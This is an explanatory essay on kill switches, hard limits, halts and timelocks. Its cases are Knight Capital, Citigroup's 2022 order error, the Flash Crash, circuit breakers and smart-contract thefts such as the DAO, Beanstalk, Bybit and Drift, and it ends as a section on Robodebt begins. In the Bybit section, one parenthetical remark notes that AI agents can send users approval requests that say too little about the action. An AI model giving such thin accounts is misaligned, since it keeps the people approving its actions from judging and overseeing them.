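Brokers run hard limits and kill switches on their own systems. Exchanges run price bands and halts, which apply to everyone.

### Knight Capital and the duty to reject orders

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the "market access rule", in November 2010. Under *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a pre-set credit or capital threshold, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must keep these financial controls under its direct and exclusive control, and its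 chief executive must certify them every year. FINRA, which supervises US brokers, says in its guidance *Market Access Rule* that firms should base this certification on periodic tests. The rule doesn't require a person to approve any order, and it lets the broker choose the thresholds.

The rule had applied to Knight for about a year when its program failed. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure to Knight's order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and still contained code that the firm had stopped using in 2003. That code relied on a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the code. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the old code's "on" setting. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

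On 1 August, 212 customer orders activated the old code on the eighth server. The code kept sending orders to the market because it could no longer detect when it had bought or sold enough.

Knight's staff had two chances to notice the problem. Before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", which named the old code. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior employees saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy.

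By the time Knight stopped the orders, it held about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. The positions had grown by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a limit of $2 million would have taken effect almost at once if it had been able to block orders.

The staff made things worse by trying to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and those servers began running the old code too. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the router kept running. Disconnecting it first would have been much cheaper. The router handled about 1% of US share trading, so other brokers could probably have handled those trades while Knight looked for the fault. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some of another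 group's trading strategies, but it had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect this router.

A human check could still have prevented the disaster if it had come before the trades. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server. A person can check eight servers in a few minutes after each software update, but nobody could have checked 4 million trades. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

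### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Knight had warnings that nobody read and a limit that couldn't stop trades. Ten years later, at Citigroup in London, a single order triggered warnings, then hard limits that worked, and was then cancelled by a person, so the three safeguards can be compared.

On 2 May 2022, a trader who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for their value. This created 349 orders worth $444 billion in total, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, which oversees the soundness of large financial firms, adds that 65 of the 711 warnings about the orders concerned hard blocks.

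| Control | What happened | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| List of 711 warnings | Only 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader overrode all the warnings that allowed it | None |
| Hard blocks | Cancelled 58 orders for being above $2 billion or 200 million shares | Stopped $248 billion |
| Final confirmation | Showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" | None |
| Checks on entry to the trading system | Rejected seven orders because of missing data or closed markets | Stopped $7 billion |
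| Automatic suspensions during trading | Paused 242 orders | Held back $163 billion |
| Trader's cancellation | Ended the whole sale about 14 minutes after it began | Stopped the last $24.6 billion |

The remaining $1.4 billion of shares were sold. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The trader checked the total before sending the order. But a data feed was down, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by −1 instead of by the index price of about $7,684. The field the trader looked at showed −58,000,000, the expected number. Because of the same missing data, the most useful warning in the list, about the basket's total value, showed only that the total couldn't be found. The final confirmation did show $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, so a bad layout only partly explains the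 error.

The hard blocks stopped more than half of the order by value without anyone having to understand it. But they applied to each stock separately, and the 291 orders that passed averaged about $670 million, more than eleven times the entire sale the trader wanted. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013. By 2022 that limit was $4 billion, which would have cancelled the whole London order. Citigroup added it in London eleven days after the incident.

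Even a $4 billion limit would have let the trader sell fifty times the intended $58 million, which is $2.9 billion. A hard limit has to allow the largest legitimate order, so it can catch only gross mistakes. Smaller mistakes still require warnings, preferably a single one showing the correct total rather than hundreds of lines about individual stocks.

Firms also need to review their limits. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident. The control suspended only 8 orders at 15%, and the FCA found that it would have suspended more at 5%.

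The staff monitoring for such errors missed this one. The usual monitoring desk had passed its work to another desk because of staff leave. The covering desk didn't act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders, and instead called colleagues and read the news to find out why the market was falling. Another team, whose system filtered out most of the alerts, sent an e-mail 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale.

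The trader found the mistake at 9:07, on a screen that showed the desk's overall exposure. The screen should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if shares rose, but it showed one of $800 million that would gain if they fell, and the figure was growing fast. The trader had clicked through two pop-ups but recognised the error from its consequences, which suggests that a reviewer may do better with evidence that doesn't repeat the original input.

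Cancelling the order then took several attempts and another three and a half minutes. The cancellation prevented most of the harm only because Citigroup's algorithm was spreading the sale over the day and had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it received. Citigroup had chosen the slow schedule to get a good average price, but it also happened to give the trader time to cancel.

A hard limit can cause harm when it is applied separately to two orders that depend on each other. In May 2018, a Citigroup client wanted to move 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number at the day's closing price. Each order exceeded the exchange's €20 million limit, so the exchange rejected both. Citigroup's staff saw that the purchase had failed, split it in two and bought 2 million shares, but they didn't notice the rejected sale until after the closing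 auction. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. Applying the limit to the pair as a whole would have avoided this, but the monitoring system couldn't identify the orders as related.

### Five seconds in the Flash Crash

A broker's limits can stop its own mistakes, but they don't help when many firms' programs each follow their instructions and prices still collapse. This happened in the US on 6 May 2010, in the Flash Crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official findings at length and analyses the trading records.

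At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis (futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Volume is normally a rough guide to how much a market can absorb, but during the crash fast trading firms were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings, according to official figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Over the whole episode, volume per minute was nearly eight times its earlier level. A rise from 10,000 to 80,000 contracts traded in a minute would raise the algorithm's target for the next minute from 900 to 7,200.

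The E-mini fell by 5.1% in about 13 minutes, and the standing orders to buy it shrank to less than 1% of their level that morning. At 2:45:28, the Chicago exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. The software is designed to interrupt a chain of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. During the pause, traders can submit new orders to match the waiting stop-loss orders, according to FIA, the futures industry's trade association.

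Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and the E-mini rose by 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause for the rally. It has an interest in saying so, and nobody can know what would have happened without the pause. But the fund company's algorithm kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery began before the original selling pressure ended. This fits the explanation that the market had mainly lacked buyers and the pause gave them time to return. Kirilenko and colleagues also favour short pauses followed by an auction that matches all the orders together, so that being a millisecond faster brings no advantage.

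Five seconds is too short for people to investigate why prices have fallen, so much of the new buying presumably came from other programs or from people who already knew what they wanted to pay. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but could be too short after a major news event. FIA also reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal but the number of waiting orders stayed much lower, so the market remained fragile.

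The pause covered only the futures. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell individual shares had programs that stopped when prices moved too far. That was sensible for each firm, but it removed buyers from the market just when sellers needed them. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* quotes the official findings that some people at these firms then stayed out because they feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about, while others traded by hand and couldn't keep up with the volume. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

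The SEC noted that the Dow Jones index had fallen by 9.16% at its low point, which wasn't enough to trigger the market-wide halt.

### The limits that followed

Regulators approved pauses for individual stocks about five weeks later. According to *New Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers*, trading in an S&P 500 stock would stop if its price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. Price bands replaced this arrangement from 2013. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* gives the US thresholds:

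| Trigger | What stops |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close | All share trading, for 15 minutes |
| S&P 500 falls 13% | All share trading, for 15 minutes |
| S&P 500 falls 20% | All share trading, for the rest of the day |
| A stock's price reaches its band and stays there for 15 seconds | That stock, for five minutes |

The 7% and 13% thresholds don't halt trading at or after 3:25 p.m. A stock's price band is usually 5%, 10% or 20% above and below its average price over the previous five minutes, depending on the stock's price and type. The band widens for many stocks near the end of the day.

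The bands combine a hard limit with a circuit breaker. No trade can take place outside the band, so a seller can't accidentally sell a $40 share for a penny, as some did in the Flash Crash. Trading pauses only if the price stays at the edge of the band. The old 10% rule could halt trading only after the price had moved.

### When halts feed on one another

A sharp fall in US share prices at the opening on 24 August 2015 severely tested the price bands. There were 1,278 trading halts that day, according to SEC figures in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves. Those products had about three halts each on average, while 80% of exchange-traded products had none.

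The safeguards on shares seem to have contributed to the halts in funds. On the New York Stock Exchange, other precautions delayed the opening of nearly half the shares that the funds held. Without those prices, traders struggled to tell what a fund was worth, and fund prices fell until they hit their bands. But missing prices can't have been the only cause, because a large fund that tracks Nasdaq shares also swung wildly, even though all the Nasdaq shares had opened on time.

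Restarting trading after a halt was also difficult. At a meeting summarised in SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*, the brokerage executive Eric Noll said that market makers, the firms that normally quote prices to buy and sell, often stayed out of the auctions after a halt, which led to further halts. A pause helps only if buyers return, as they did after the five-second pause in 2010. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* proposed consistent halt procedures for shares, funds and futures.

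### Selling before the door closes

A halt can also change what people do before it starts. An investor who needs to sell today and sees the market down 6% may worry that a halt at 7% will leave her unable to trade while bad news arrives. If she sells immediately, she pushes the market closer to the halt, which gives other investors more reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare a market with a circuit breaker to the same market without one. Investors in the model normally adjust their holdings as news arrives. During a halt they can't, so shares become riskier to hold, and the price when trading stops has to be low enough that someone will still hold them. Investors foresee this and sell in advance. As the market nears the threshold, prices swing more and become increasingly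 likely to fall far enough to trigger the halt.

The researchers then measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold in E-mini trading from 2013 to 2020. Volatility and trading volume rose as the distance shrank, and volatility rose faster close to the threshold, as the model predicts. This is reasonable but not conclusive support. Bad news makes prices volatile as it drives them down, so some of this pattern would probably appear without a circuit breaker.

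Others argue that halts prevent panic. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare a collapse in share prices to a bank run, in which people rush to get out because they expect others to. Halting trading can break that cycle if the fear is unfounded. In the model of Chen and colleagues, a circuit breaker can make investors better or worse off overall, according to the abstract of an earlier version reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023). It is more likely to help when people are mostly speculating irrationally, and to hurt when they are trading to reduce their risks.

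The clearest failure was in China. In January 2016 it introduced a market-wide trading halt triggered by a 5% move. The halt took effect on two of its first four days, and the authorities then abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and made prices slower to adjust to new information.

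In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports Chen's view that a threshold should be wider where prices normally move more. If share prices followed a random walk with a typical daily movement (one standard deviation) of 1%, a fall of 5% within a day would almost never happen. With a typical movement of 2.5%, it would happen on about 11 trading days a year. Large falls are more common in real markets than in this calculation, so a 5% threshold in a volatile market would interrupt ordinary trading even more often.

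The US halts of March 2020 are harder to judge. The market-wide circuit breaker had stopped trading only once since its introduction in 1988, and then did so four times in ten days at the start of the pandemic. Chen found no obvious signs of dysfunction as prices approached the threshold, and thinks the market would probably have managed without the halts. Prices had good reason to fall because investors were learning that much of the economy would close. The halts may have done little good, but the market kept working after them, so they don't seem to have done the damage that China's did.

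Chen recommends looking for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on price alone. The Chicago exchange's pause comes closer to this because it responds to a chain of automatic selling rather than to a fall from the previous day's price. It also lasts only five seconds, so investors have little reason to rush to sell before it starts. The exchange used it at least 77 times in 2010, mostly in energy and agricultural contracts. Closing the market unnecessarily for the rest of the day would do far more harm than an unnecessary pause, because it could trap people in positions they urgently need to sell.

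### Restarting and cancelling trades

Software was better than people at stopping quickly in all three failures. At Knight, an automatic stop could have halted trading within seconds, while people took 45 minutes. At Citigroup, automatic controls stopped or suspended about $418 billion of orders before the trader cancelled the rest. Stopping is also a simpler decision than trading, because a program can detect that it has passed a limit without determining the cause.

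Whether a restart can be automatic depends more on what caused the halt. A brief pause across a whole market can end automatically, since an auction lets every participant decide what to offer. A firm whose own program has malfunctioned shouldn't restart it on a timer, because the fault will still be there. Someone has to find the fault first, with the program disconnected. Knight's staff tried to find theirs while the program was still connected.

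People also have to decide what to do with trades already made. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the Flash Crash, according to Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*. This protected people who had sold shares for almost nothing, but it also took shares away from buyers, some of whom may already have resold them. A buyer who fears that the exchange will cancel her purchase has less reason to buy during a crash, when the market most needs buyers. CME Group therefore asked for uniform rules, set in advance, on which trades exchanges would cancel or reprice. Such rules let people make the difficult judgment about fairness before they know who will gain from it.

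People with the authority to release halted orders can undo an automatic stop. At Citigroup, the desk that monitored suspended orders could also release them. The staff covering for that desk on 2 May 2022 didn't know a Citigroup order was behind the market's fall. If they had assumed the 242 suspensions were false alarms caused by a volatile morning, they could have sent up to $163 billion of mistaken orders back to the market.

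## What have smart-contract exploits shown about code nobody can stop?

After the Flash Crash, exchanges could cancel more than 20,000 trades because they kept the official record of trades. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, so usually no single organisation can correct it. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds digital money and pays it out according to its code. When someone sends the contract a valid instruction, the computers run the code, agree on the result and add it to the record.

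Suppose the online shop put its refund budget into a smart contract that pays £60 for each accepted complaint. If a mistake in the code let anyone claim, the first person to notice could empty the budget, and the shop could not ask a bank to reverse the payments. They would be final unless the developers had built in a delay or a way to intervene, or the people who run the blockchain's computers agreed to change its record.

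### Delays, signatures and pauses

Developers mostly use three controls:

- A timelock is a mandatory delay before a change takes effect, such as two days between the approval of new code and its first use. It works as a veto window only if someone has the power to cancel the change. Otherwise it just gives users time to take their money out.
- Multi-signature approval means that several people, such as any three of five, must sign a transaction before it takes effect. It is ratification by a group.
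- An emergency pause lets a person or group chosen in advance suspend all or part of the program.

### The DAO's 27 days

The DAO was an investment fund run by a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. It had raised more than $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. In June 2016 an attacker used a flaw in its code to move about 3.6 million ether, a third of the fund, into an offshoot fund.

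Nobody could stop the transfers out of The DAO, but its rules imposed a set-up period on any offshoot. Ethereum's creator Buterin (2016) explained in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* that the attacker therefore couldn't withdraw the ether for about another 27 days. He described a proposed software update that would block withdrawals from The DAO and its offshoots, leaving time to discuss whether to give the money back.

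The community then considered a more drastic update that would take the ether from the attacker. In mid-July, the Ethereum Foundation's *To fork or not to fork* (2016) announced that a vote would decide the default setting in its software, and warned that time was short. The people running the computers could still choose either version. Some accepted the reversal and others kept the original record, so the ledger split in two. The version with the reversal is still called Ethereum, and the other, Ethereum Classic, has a much smaller following, according to the law firm Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026).

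The delay helped partly by luck, since it was meant for organising new funds, not for catching thieves. A whole network is also unlikely to rewrite its record for a small theft. Buterin advised developers not to put more than about $10 million into one contract unless the community could readily agree to repair it. A limit like that reduces the loss even if nobody responds in time.

### Compound's seven days

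Compound is a lending service built from smart contracts. It rewards users with a token called COMP, whose holders vote on changes to the code. On 29 September 2021 an update that voters had unanimously approved took effect, and a mistake in it let some users claim far too much COMP.

The founder of the company that originally developed Compound said nobody could switch off the mistaken reward payments, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*. Any change had to go through a review period, a vote and a timelock, which together took seven days. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* (2021) explains that the company had deliberately given up direct control, and that the delay was meant to stop anyone from rushing through malicious code.

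Within hours, a member proposed suspending the rewards. The proposal won its vote, but he cancelled it because it would have broken other programs that relied on claiming COMP. A more careful repair took effect on 8 October, nine days after the faulty update. By then, users had wrongly claimed about 363,000 COMP, of which they returned 163,000, according to Compound (2021). The 200,000 still missing were worth about $60 million.

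Soon after the discovery, The Block had reported about 168,000 wrongly claimed COMP, so more than half of the wrong claims came after the problem was public. A pause on claims could have prevented most of these later ones, but it would also have interrupted programs that depended on being able to claim. The seven-day process had also failed to catch the mistake in the original update. It gave people time to review the code, but any who read it missed the error.

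The same delay can be valuable when the change is hostile. In 2024 a group bought COMP and narrowly won a vote to send 499,000 COMP, worth $24 million, to a vault it controlled. Security reviewers had flagged its earlier attempts as a possible attack. The two sides reached a truce before the payment, according to Blockworks' *Compound considers fee redistribution after $24M COMP truce*. If the payment had immediately followed the vote, the other members would have had much less to bargain with.

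### A day's delay before the vote counted

Beanstalk issued a digital currency meant to be worth a dollar. Under its emergency process, a proposed change could take effect after 24 hours if two-thirds of the voting power supported it, according to Halborn's *Explained*.

In April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal that looked like a donation to Ukraine but would also give the attacker Beanstalk's funds. The developers thought it "very strange" but didn't realise it was an attack. A day later, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion, used it to get enough votes, passed the proposal and repaid the loan, all in one transaction. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* puts the losses at about $180 million. The attacker kept about $76 million, and much of the rest disappeared as the currency collapsed. Beanstalk then offered the attacker a reward for returning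 90% of the money (Morris 2022, *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto*).

The 24-hour delay ended before anyone could see that the proposal had enough votes. A second delay, between the vote and the payment, would have given users time to see that a proposal to empty the fund had passed. Counting only votes that people held before the proposal appeared would have made the one-transaction loan useless. An emergency route also needs a narrower purpose than Beanstalk's had. Its members might reasonably have wanted a way to stop the program within a day, but this route could change anything, including who owned the money.

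### Three signatures on a false display

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept much of its money in a wallet that needed at least three people to approve each transaction. In February 2025 they approved one that let thieves take more than $1.4 billion, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025).

The thieves had broken into the computer of a developer at the company that supplied the wallet software and altered the page that Bybit's staff used. According to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM, the page showed a routine transfer between two of Bybit's own wallets. The transaction the staff signed instead changed the wallet's code and gave the thieves control.

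All three signers saw the same false page, so the second and third signatures added almost no protection. A wrongly displayed number had also misled Citigroup's trader, though no attacker was involved.

Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends that signers use a separate, secure computer to work out what a transaction will do. They should then compare its digital fingerprint, character by character, with the one on the device that signs it. This makes the check independent of the wallet's website, but it is tedious, so signers may start to skip it. (AI agents can also send their users approval requests that say too little about the action.)

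Changing the code of Bybit's wallet apparently required only the same approvals as an ordinary payment. A timelock on code changes, but not on payments, would have delayed this transaction without slowing the exchange's daily business. Someone would still have had to notice the pending change, preferably through an alert that didn't come from the same website.

### Freezing stolen money

In May 2025 thieves took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. The validators, who run the computers that process Sui's transactions, froze $162 million of it by refusing transactions from two of the thieves' addresses. According to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026), Sui's validators and their backers then voted on changing the software to recover the money, with votes weighted by how much each had staked. The Sui Foundation abstained, and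 90.9% voted in favour. The money went to a wallet that needed four of six signatures to release it.

About three-quarters of the money was recoverable because the thieves hadn't yet moved it off Sui. The validators could freeze it quickly and leave a slower vote to settle the harder question of who should get it.

A theft from the exchange Balancer in November 2025 comes close to a natural experiment. Balancer had given its pools of money a pause function that expired after a fixed period, so that the pools would eventually run without anyone in control. The attack succeeded in the older pools, where that period had ended. Balancer's team could still pause the newer pools, and did so after a monitoring company detected the attack. The pools may have differed in other ways, but the older ones do not appear to have gained anything that day from losing the pause function.

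Freezes can also be incomplete. Another blockchain, Sonic, froze addresses linked to the Balancer theft within two hours, but the freeze didn't cover every way of authorising a transfer, and 78.5% of the money there was lost.

### The thefts of 2026

Thieves took more than $630 million from smart-contract services in April 2026, according to Halborn's *Month in Review* (2026). Two thefts made up about nine-tenths of that.

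On 1 April, thieves took about $285 million from Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, in twelve minutes. After posing as a trading firm for months, they had tricked members of Drift's Security Council into signing transactions in advance. Five days before the theft, Drift had moved to a new council in which two of five signatures were enough and changes took effect immediately. Changes had previously been delayed, typically by 24 to 72 hours, according to the security company Range's *Inside the Drift Exploit*. With that delay, the thieves' changes, which included removing the withdrawal limits, would have been public for at least a day. Beanstalk's experience suggests that this might not have been enough, although an unexplained removal of withdrawal limits looks more suspicious than a donation.

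On 18 April 2026, thieves forged a message to a system that moves assets between blockchains. Only one verifier had to confirm the message, so they obtained $292 million of an unbacked token issued by Kelp DAO, which they used as collateral to borrow real ether. Kelp prevented about $95 million in further losses by pausing its contracts, according to *Analysis of the April 2026 KelpDAO LayerZero Exploit* (2026) from the investment site Value The Markets.

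The thieves left part of the ether on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. Two to three days after the theft, Arbitrum's Security Council moved it out of their reach. The frozen ether was worth about $71 million, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026), or roughly a quarter of the total stolen. Clapp's *DeFi's security crisis* (2026) reports that the thieves then hurried to convert about $175 million of the rest into bitcoin. They would probably have done so anyway, but thieves who see part of their haul frozen know to move whatever is left.

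Later in the year, several operators halted entire blockchains. The table draws on three entries from the writer Molly White's running record of such failures: *Blockstream pauses Liquid Network*, *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* and *Bitget crypto exchange hacked for $388 million, pauses withdrawals*.

| Target | Money taken or exposed | Response | Result |
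|---|---|---|---|
| Tectonic, on the Cronos blockchain (August) | More than $75 million | Halt of the whole blockchain for almost 24 hours | About $6 million had already left |
| Two services on the Neutron blockchain (September) | $9.5 million | Halt of Neutron, then of the connected Cosmos Hub for about 24 hours | $1.8 million had already left |
| Liquid Network (September) | About $320 million | Halt of the network | The takers said they were well-meaning researchers, and the developers were still trying to contact them on 6 September |
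| Bitget, an ordinary exchange (September) | $387.5 million | Freeze by two companies that issue digital dollars | $318,000 frozen |

A pause after a theft can still work if the thieves need time to get the money out. The Cronos thieves had moved only about 8% of the stolen money to another blockchain before the halt. The DAO's 27-day delay also helped by keeping stolen money within reach. The Bitget thieves, however, had exchanged nearly all of theirs for currencies that no company can freeze, so the freeze caught less than 0.1%.

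Some attacks end too quickly for a pause to stop them. White reports in *K3 Capital's yield-bearing sBOLD vault drained in flash loan attack* that thieves and copycats emptied a $3.4 million fund run by K3 Capital within minutes, and that the firm paused it 40 minutes after the theft began.

Much of the compensation in 2026 came from other companies rather than from recovered money. A relief fund for victims of the Kelp theft had raised more than $300 million by the end of April, and the digital-dollar issuer Tether committed $127.5 million to a recovery pool for Drift's users. Victims of smaller thefts can't count on such help.

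### How quickly people intervene

Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. In 601 of them, with losses of $9.6 billion, they judged that an emergency control could in principle have helped, and someone used one in 130 cases. They verified the details of 52 interventions:

| Who could intervene | Cases | Typical time to contain the attack | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed group of key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38% |
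| A council with delegated powers | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54% |
| A vote or community-wide agreement | 5 | Days to weeks | 88% |

These figures are not good evidence that slower decisions work better. The five cases in the last row include the DAO reversal and the Cetus vote, in which a delay or a freeze had already kept the money in place. The fastest attacks also fall to key holders, and many of those attacks may be over before anyone can respond. The difference between 38% and 54% is probably too small to mean much with only nine councils.

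The researchers also propose a formula for choosing between such arrangements. The expected cost is *C* + *P* × (*T* × *R* + *B*), where *C* is the cost to users' trust of having the power at all, *P* is the probability of an attack, *T* is the time to contain it, *R* is the loss per minute and *B* is the disruption from the intervention. (Their full version adds this up over different kinds of attack.)

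Suppose a $60 million fund has a 5% chance each year of an attack that drains $200,000 a minute, and stopping it causes $1 million of disruption. Key holders who respond in 30 minutes limit the loss to $6 million, for an expected cost of $350,000 a year before counting *C*. A council that takes 75 minutes loses $15 million, for an expected cost of $800,000 a year. The key holders are the better choice if their extra power costs less than $450,000 a year in lost trust.

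The formula doesn't cap the loss, so it gives wrong results for very fast attacks. Drift lost about $24 million a minute. At that rate the fund would be empty in under three minutes, and neither group would save anything. Only a control that acts beforehand, such as a timelock or a hard limit on withdrawals, could help.

Some developers now write hard limits that the network checks before a transaction takes effect. With Phylax's Credible Layer, for example, a service lists states that should never occur, and the network simulates each transaction and drops any that would produce one. Elem and Talmon write that this gives no false positives by construction. That is true only if the rules are right, because a badly written rule would block legitimate transactions every time. Like any hard limit, the rules also stop only what the people who wrote them anticipated.

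### Stopping should be faster than changing

It makes sense to let a few people stop a program quickly but to require a delay and wider agreement for anything that alters it, because a change to the code can give away everything the program holds, while a pause mostly makes users wait. Compound had no quick way to stop payments, so stopping them took as long as rewriting the code. Beanstalk and Drift lacked the required delay and wider agreement for changes.

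If the price data fail at Liqwid, another lending service, its core team can halt the markets within 5 to 15 minutes using one signature. A separate group of guardians can also pause them. As with a faulty trading program, someone has to repair a faulty contract before restarting it, so a pause that ends automatically must last until the repair is done. Compound needed nine days to fix its mistake, so a three-day pause would have ended too early.

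Stopping code can also harm its users. The halt on Cronos shut out every user for most of a day, including people who had nothing to do with Tectonic. A pause in a lending market can prevent borrowers from repaying in time, and someone who gains control of the pause could hold users' money hostage. Curve, an exchange, reduces that risk by letting its emergency committee stop certain payments but not freeze deposits or withdrawals. Narrower interventions don't seem less effective. In the 52 verified cases, interventions aimed at an account or a single feature had an average success of 43.5%, compared with 40.4% for those that stopped a whole service or network. But the narrower ones may have dealt with simpler attacks.

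The Arbitrum freeze needed signatures from nine of the Security Council's twelve members, and releasing the money needed a separate vote, which passed by 11 May. But the council stopped the ether from moving by changing the network's core code. According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), it added a function that could act in the name of another address and removed it in the same step. One commenter on the announcement supported the decision but pointed out that nothing limits this power to recovering stolen money.

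### Whether anyone should hold the power

Some people think that whatever the code allows should stand, even when the result looks like theft. In a letter reported by Fortune (2016), someone claiming to be the DAO attacker argued that the ether was rightfully theirs because the code allowed the withdrawals. Few investors can have understood the terms that way. Travers Smith, writing about English law, doubts that a court would treat code as the whole agreement even if the parties wanted it to.

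A stronger argument for unstoppable code is that those who can freeze a thief's money can freeze anyone's. The newsletter Cryptopolitan (2026) called Arbitrum's decision appropriate in practice, but objected that the network had shown it could take money from a user's wallet without consent. Issuers of digital currencies already use such powers for more than recovering stolen funds. In January 2026, Tether froze $182 million linked to Venezuela's state oil company. People will disagree about whether that was legitimate, but someone who wants money beyond the reach of governments has reason to worry. Investigators may also trace stolen money to the wrong person, who could lose it before a court hears the case.

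Administrators can also be the weak point. At Bybit and Drift, thieves reached the money through the people whose signatures were supposed to protect it, which can't happen with a contract that has no administrators.

Code that nobody can stop can still contain mistakes, and then nobody can limit the damage. Euler, a lending service without an immediate override, lost $197 million in 2023 and had to negotiate with the attacker to get money back. Most of the disagreement is about whether such mistakes are a greater danger than a corrupt or deceived administrator with the power to pause the code. The answer probably changes as a program ages, because new code is more likely to contain undiscovered flaws. Once code has held large sums for years without trouble, the ability to pause it is less useful, but the risk from the administrator remains.

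Users can weigh that risk only if they know who holds the power. A scan of 166 blockchains found 16 with a working function for freezing funds and another 19 that could add one with fairly small changes. VeChain, one of the 16, objected that its blocklist wasn't a hidden administrator power because its users had voted for it. Travers Smith suspects that many Arbitrum users didn't know what the network's council could do, although the council's powers were part of the published design.

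Some services give up their power to intervene. StakeWise's emergency group recovered $20.7 million after the Balancer theft, then began a vote to renounce the power it had used. Elem and Talmon recommend tying the end of a pause power to evidence about the code, such as a mathematical proof that it works as intended or a long bug-bounty period in which nobody finds a serious bug. The power to pause Balancer's older pools had expired on a fixed date, before anyone had found the flaw behind the theft.

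## What have automated benefits decisions shown about deciding against people?

People who lost money in a smart contract had chosen to use it, but someone who relies on unemployment pay can't choose the software that assesses her claim, and she usually can't see its rules. Governments in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands used software in making adverse decisions about benefits, meaning decisions that take something from a person or refuse them something. The amount of human involvement varied, but all three governments wrongly accused large numbers of people.

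### A year's pay divided by 26

In Australia, the benefit for each fortnight depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. The tax office knew only what each employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole financial year. From 2015 to 2019, the scheme that Australians call Robodebt filled this gap by spreading the pay evenly, a method called income averaging. National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by Australia's federal corruption watchdog, sets out the steps:

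1. The software took a person's annual pay from tax records.
2. It divided the pay equally among the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the result with what the person had reported earning in each fortnight.
4. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to explain the difference.
5. If the person didn't show that the original report was right, the department demanded the money back.

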